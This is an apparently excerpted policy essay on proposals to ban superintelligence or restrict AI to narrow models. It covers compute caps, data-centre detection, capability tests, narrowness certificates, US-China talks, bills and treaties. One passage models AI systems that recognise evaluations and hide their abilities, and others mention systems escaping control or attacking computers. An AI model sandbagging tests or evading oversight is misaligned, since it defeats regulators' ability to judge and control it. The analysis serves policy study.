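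Satellites can find the larger data centres. In one study, software that analysed satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, but none of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

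Whether that matters depends on the cap. Aguirre and Miotti both propose 10^27 FLOP, and two other proposals set the cap at 10^25 and 10^24. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each cap, again assuming its chips run at 40% of full speed.

| Cap | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |

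The advocates are largely right that a cap of 10^27 operations could be enforced. A project small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take so long to reach the cap that its chips would be obsolete before it finished. A cap of 10^24 would be harder to enforce, because a site just small enough to avoid detection could exceed it in a few days.

Records also have gaps. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China despite years of export controls. A cap on domestic developers should be easier to enforce because the leading companies are well known and their employees could report violations.

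### How a fixed cap ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run at a cap C after t years achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

at the start. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP and gains of 3 times a year, a run after three years is worth 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the original efficiency. With gains of 6 times a year, it is worth 216 times as much, or about 2.2 × 10^29.

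Both rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Over three years, the total gain could be between 6 and nearly 150 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined results from many tests, produced higher estimates, so a rate of 6 times a year is high but plausible. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and skills such as hacking may improve at a different rate.

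Advocates can answer that a government could lower the cap as efficiency improves. To keep the cap at the same level of ability for three years, the government would have to lower it from 10^27 to 3.7 × 10^25 at the slower rate of improvement, or to 4.6 × 10^24 at the faster one. A site with 10,000 H100s could then exceed the cap in 107 days or 13 days, instead of eight years, which would make violations much harder to detect.

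A lower cap would also start to cover narrow models. A successor to the DNA model Evo 2 trained with just over twice as much computation would exceed the lower of those two figures. Lawmakers would then need an exemption for narrow models, and regulators would have to decide which models qualified.

Someone also has to adjust the limit. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold but sets no formula for doing so, and Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. That threshold triggers safety duties, whereas a government trying to hold ability constant would have to lower its threshold.

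### What a delay is worth

A cap that ages can still buy time. The computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If efficiency improves threefold each year as well, the two together multiply the effective computation by 12. A fixed cap would stop the first kind of growth but leave the second. The progress that would have taken three years without a cap would then take

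3 × (ln 4 + ln g) ÷ ln g

years once the leading developers had reached it. That is 6.8 years if g is 3, and 5.3 years if g is 6, so the cap buys between about two and four years. Even Amodei, who opposes a pause, sees value in a delay of a year or two.

This estimate assumes that a cap wouldn't affect efficiency research. A cap could slow that research by ruling out the largest experiments, or speed it up by leaving companies with no other way to improve their models.

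### What training totals leave out

A model can also improve after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from refining models and letting them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A cap on training doesn't limit the computing power a model uses to answer. Aguirre's separate cap on running speed would, but it is high enough to allow 250,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed. A much lower cap would affect ordinary services with millions of users. Inspectors would also have to watch data centres continuously, because people keep using a model after its training ends.

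Distillation causes a related problem, because a new model that learns from a stronger one can gain abilities that took far more computation to develop the first time. A threshold based only on the computation used to train the new model will be a poor guide to its abilities. Distillation alone wouldn't break a strict ban, because if nobody had built a model above the cap, there would be none to learn from. But it could spread the abilities of models at the cap to models that take much less computation to train. A law could count the original model's computation too, if the regulator knew which model the developer had used.

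Open-weight models limit what any new law can achieve. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the gap was still a matter of months. If a law takes a year to pass and the gap stays this small, developers will probably have published open-weight models as capable as today's best closed ones before the law takes effect. A government could then forbid developers to publish stronger ones, but people would keep their existing copies and could improve them by fine-tuning.

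### Testing ability directly

A government could instead regulate models according to what they can do. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor leading systems for dangerous capabilities from development onwards. In ControlAI's draft, ministers could specify tests of precursor skills, and the results would count as evidence but not be conclusive. These tests would remain useful as training became more efficient, and they would cover gains from distillation and longer reasoning.

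Evaluators can measure how often a model completes particular tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt or gave the model too little time or too few tools. An evaluator who never let Gemini correct its proofs, for example, would have underestimated its ability to solve olympiad problems.

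Models that recognise a test make failures less informative still. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 90% of the time with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If a model with the ability recognised the test half the time and hid what it could do, the test would detect the ability only 45% of the time. The chance that a model with a clean result had the ability would then be about 12%. A regulator who didn't know about the hiding would underestimate that chance by a factor of five.

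Another weakness of ability tests is that they can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the system that the law forbids may already exist. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before starting, so a regulator can use a compute threshold to refuse permission in advance. Regulators could test the model at intervals during training, but they would still have to monitor computation to know that the training was taking place. Ability tests can therefore usefully supplement compute thresholds, but they can't replace them in a law meant to prevent dangerous systems from being built.

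### Certifying that a model is narrow

A developer who wanted an exemption for a narrow model would have to show what the model can't do. Nobody can prove this for every skill, and an inspector can't safely generalise from a few failures. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may fail at some simple tasks and still do well at harder ones.

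A more modest certificate, stating only that a model isn't general, is feasible. Suppose an inspector has a list of 500 varied skills and tests a model on 50 of them, chosen at random. If the model has a tenth of the skills on the list, the chance that the inspector finds none of them is about 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Random testing can therefore expose a broadly capable model quickly, as long as the model doesn't hide its abilities. But if the model has just one unexpected skill on the list, the inspector will miss it 90% of the time, so the tests couldn't show that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill.

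Tests of a model's skills would be least reliable for a model cut down from a general one, so an inspector would also need to check whether a little retraining restored the skills it had lost.

If a model was trained from scratch on one field, its training history is better evidence that it is narrow than any test. An inspector doesn't need to test a network on contract law if it was trained only on protein sequences and can read and produce nothing else. The inspector does need to be sure that the training record is true. Ansari describes a method in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector can then repeat parts of the training and check that the results match the saved copies.

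The inspector can check the training record without repeating all of the training. If 10 of the record's 1,000 segments are false, repeating 50 segments chosen at random would catch at least one false segment about 40% of the time, and repeating 300 would do so about 97% of the time. The method still needs research before a regulator could rely on it for large models, but specialist models are often small enough for an inspector to repeat much or all of the training.

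Weather models, protein models and small image classifiers could qualify for this kind of certificate. Most medical chatbots and coding assistants could not, because their records would show that they started as general models. The certificate would establish only that a model was narrow, so the regulator would still have to judge whether its field was dangerous.

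## Would governments agree, and would rivals follow?

Inspectors can enforce a limit on general systems only in countries that have adopted one. Opponents of a national ban say rival countries would keep building them, so the ban would weaken the country that passed it without making anyone safer.

### The rivalry objection

If the United States stopped its companies from building more powerful general models and China did not, American companies would gradually lose customers to Chinese ones, and would probably lose some researchers too. The American armed forces would fall behind in fields such as intelligence analysis and cyberattack, and the gap might keep widening if AI systems can speed up AI research. The danger would remain, because a system that escaped control in China could attack computers anywhere. Raus adds that American companies would have to defend their networks with models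 that had stopped improving, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek kept improving theirs.

A British ban would do even less to reduce the danger. It would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move their work to California.

Campaigners reply that a system nobody can control is no use to the country that builds it. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that an arms race would endanger the countries leading it, because they could lose control of military systems that use AI. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every nation.

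A simple calculation shows how much this reply can achieve. Suppose two countries can each race to build a superintelligence. A country gains 10 if it wins and keeps control, and loses 10 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both countries lose 100.

- If both countries race with equal chances, the gains and losses from winning cancel out on average, and each expects −100q.
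- If only the rival races, the country that holds back expects −10(1 − q) − 100q, which is worse.
- If neither races, both get 0.
- If only one country races, it expects 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is above 0 only when q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

With these numbers, a country whose rival is certain to race is better off racing too, however dangerous the system is. The campaigners' reply is therefore a weak argument for acting alone but a much better one for an agreement, as long as the leaders on both sides put the risk above 9%. A leader who thought it was 2% would want to break the agreement, while one who thought it was 30% would want to keep it even without inspectors.

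Acting alone can still make sense if a second competitor makes disaster much more likely, perhaps because both then cut corners. If the risk is 10% with one country racing, the country that holds back has an expected payoff of −19. It should stay out if joining would raise the risk above 19%.

The dispute therefore depends on what leaders believe, and their statements support both sides. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that keeping America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A leader could also accept that such systems are dangerous in general and still trust his own engineers to control theirs.

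The reply applies only to systems that nobody can control. A reliable coding agent or research assistant is an asset, and a country that allowed only narrow models would give it up while its rivals kept it. The rivalry objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that permits only narrow models than against a ban on superintelligence.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). In November he repeated his opposition to global rules at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that people must manage carefully. At home, The Standard reports, his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring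 companies to get a license before they release new models, but it includes some national security measures. Otherwise he relies on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September.

President Xi Jinping sounds more willing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for shared rules and technical standards in July, and in Shenzhen urged the United States and China to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. But China has not offered to limit how capable its models become. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion, which gives the government a lot of control over what chatbots tell people. The rules exempt research that developers don't offer to the public, so they give the government very little control over a powerful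 model that stays inside a laboratory.

China also opposed America's November rule on renting chips remotely, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That rule is aimed at Chinese companies, so the objection is weak evidence of how China would treat a limit that applied equally to both countries.

The US and China agreed in May to open a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they agreed to continue it, which the US calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards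 he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. However, China's published account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

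Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel can operate, both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). An obvious candidate is an agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any deal harder.

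None of this restricts model training. The channel could still matter for a later agreement, because each government would learn how often the other's developers lose control of their systems. If leaders on both sides saw many reports of this, they might raise their estimates of the risk.

### The UN and Britain

Other governments are more worried but have less influence over the leading developers. In the week Trump spoke at the UN, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls but said the situation required practical measures, such as licences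 and criminal liability for executives.

In September, the UK government refused to back the bill to ban superintelligence, saying it was not the right approach. It left open narrower measures aimed at risks to national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

By the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was much more alarmed. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remained "highly uncertain". It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency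 to seek a "Manchester Compact".

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

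None of these limits how general or powerful a model may be, but a binding version of the first could have much the same effect as a ban. Developers would have to show that people could control a more capable system before building it, and if the institute was right that nobody has reliable evidence of this, they would have to stop.

Burnham has not proposed a binding version of the compact. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), he hopes to conclude it at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 but acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any wording he regarded as global regulation.

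### Could the bills become law?

The American bill to ban superintelligence has gone to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Republicans controlled both chambers and its chances of passing were poor.

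The November elections improved those chances, but probably not enough. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and one of them, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda from the first day. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, they would need at least four Republican senators to pass it and 11 to override a veto by Trump.

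A narrower law looks more likely. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is working on a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, according to Lau and colleagues. It would expand safety incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to help write AI bills.

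The British bill faces a different obstacle. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's help because the government controls most of Parliament's time. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to adopt the bill, a small share of a Parliament with 650 MPs and several hundred peers.

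Some politicians who share the campaigners' fears still doubt that a ban is practical. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called the idea highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would be more likely to obstruct it than join it (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested leaving narrow AI to the regulators of each field, such as healthcare, and consulting on new rules for general systems, including a legal duty to let the AI Security Institute test them. His proposal uses the campaigners' distinction between narrow and general AI to decide which systems need testing, without banning any.

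### What the public and prominent supporters want

In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This gives politicians a reason to act, but it is weak evidence of support for a ban, because some voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills or jobs. A more useful poll would ask about a specific policy and mention its drawbacks, since someone who opposes superintelligence might still object to losing a general chatbot.

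In October 2025, a group that included Nobel Prize winners, AI researchers and religious leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Miotti notes that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

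The alliance is unusually broad, although these three no longer hold the offices that made them influential. Their statement is milder than the American bill, whose ban is permanent, and would allow superintelligence if both conditions were met. Neither the statement nor the bill would confine developers to narrow models.

### Draft treaties

Researchers have drafted agreements that governments could adopt if they changed their minds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by a limit on computation. It borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

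*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its old name. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban would presumably cover ways to train powerful models on chips that inspectors don't track. People would keep access to today's AI applications as long as these were safe, so the agreement would freeze general AI near its present level without trying to replace it with narrow models.

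The limit on research addresses a weakness of compute caps: as training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models under the same cap. It is also the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and a short program. Scher and colleagues make verification central because the parties don't trust one another, and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

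A treaty also needs a policy towards countries that stay out, since one capable outsider could defeat its purpose. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to start with bilateral agreements, back them with "credible deterrence", and use the West's control of advanced chips as leverage. Similarly, the American bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

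Chip controls could work well against a country with no advanced chip industry. China is a harder case. Bessent thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would give the coalition some time. But commercial pressure can erode the controls. By May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If the 880,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of full speed, they could together reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP in

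10^27 ÷ (880,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.8 × 10^6 seconds

or about 33 days.

Deterrence has limits too. Sanctions might change a small country's plans, but threatening to destroy a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to help prevent. Such a treaty therefore needs China as a founding member, as MIRI's draft assumes.

### Three earlier agreements

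Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before. Nuclear non-proliferation, the ban on biological weapons and the 14-day limit on embryo research had very different results. The table compares the conditions for each with those for powerful general AI.

| Technology | Can outsiders detect it? | Commercial value | Who could build or do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Often, because they need enriched uranium or plutonium | None for the weapons, high for nuclear power | A few governments at first |
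| Biological weapons | Rarely, because ordinary laboratories can make them | None for the weapons, high for the biology behind them | Many governments |
| Embryo research beyond 14 days | Usually, once scientists publish | Low | Nobody when Britain adopted the limit |
| Powerful general AI | Large training projects yes, research and copied models rarely | Very high | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |

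**Nuclear weapons.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

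The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held partly because bomb material is hard to make in secret. Advanced chips are also hard to make in secret, so controlling them could help enforce a ban on superintelligence, as long as training a dangerous model requires a lot of them. But the treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, while the ban would require the countries most advanced in AI to give up the most.

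An arms treaty between the two leading powers is therefore a closer comparison. Lord Hunt points to a nuclear agreement of the 1980s, probably the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. It shows that bitter rivals can accept inspections, but also that such agreements can end. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

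President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries. He could do this because his advisers saw little military use for them and America had nuclear weapons. Governments then agreed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States argued that inspections would miss cheaters and expose companies' secrets.

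This case supports both sides of the rivalry argument. A country did give up a weapon it considered a poor asset, as the campaigners hope countries will with superintelligence. But its main rival publicly agreed and then secretly cheated. An AI treaty without inspections would be open to the same cheating, and AI companies would have even more valuable secrets to protect from inspectors.

**Embryo research.** In 1984 a British committee chaired by Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days when Warnock proposed the limit, so nobody had to give anything up. The limit was also easy to understand, and the scientists depended on licences and public money. In 2016 researchers grew embryos for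 almost two weeks and stopped before the limit.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab came under pressure once scientists could reach it. In 2021 the leading international society for stem cell research dropped its absolute ban on going further and recommended deciding case by case. This suggests that governments should set a limit before anyone can cross it, which is a good argument for banning superintelligence now. The argument is weaker for general models, because companies already sell them and generality is much harder to measure than 14 days.

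AI differs most from all three in its commercial value. The agreements still allowed civilian reactors, medicine and most embryo research. A ban on superintelligence could follow that pattern by leaving existing products on sale, but companies and their investors would still have to give up the product they hope will be worth the most. A rule that allowed only narrow models would go further and remove products that people use every day.

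### Options short of a ban

A government that doubts its rivals would join a ban could start with a less drastic measure such as pacing, which means slowing development without stopping it. Amodei supports pacing, and a country can do it alone for as long as its lead lasts. If its developers were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while a rival continued at full speed, the rival would catch up after 16 months. The leading country would have made eight months of progress by then, with twice as long to study each step. Miotti objects that slowing down does nothing to remove the threat of extinction. He is right if control is impossible, but if researchers can solve the problem, the extra time could help them a great deal.

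Another option is licensing. Aguirre wants developers to show that a system is safe and controllable before they build it and again before they release it, and he wants countries to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. This would give even a country without leading developers some power over foreign companies that want its customers. But a company could still use a dangerous model internally without selling it in that country. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a licence would have covered it only if OpenAI's own government had required one.

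A third possibility is to restrict only automated AI research. Burnham calls such research a dangerous tipping point, and Aguirre wants countries to halt it. This limit would leave today's chatbots, coding agents and scientific tools on the market, so the public would lose much less than under a ban on general systems. But rivals would find it hard to check whether others were complying. A data centre looks the same from outside whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments, and a company could describe an automated project as one that its staff supervised. A government that expected automated research to give its rival a decisive lead would be especially reluctant to stop without a way to see inside that rival's laboratories.
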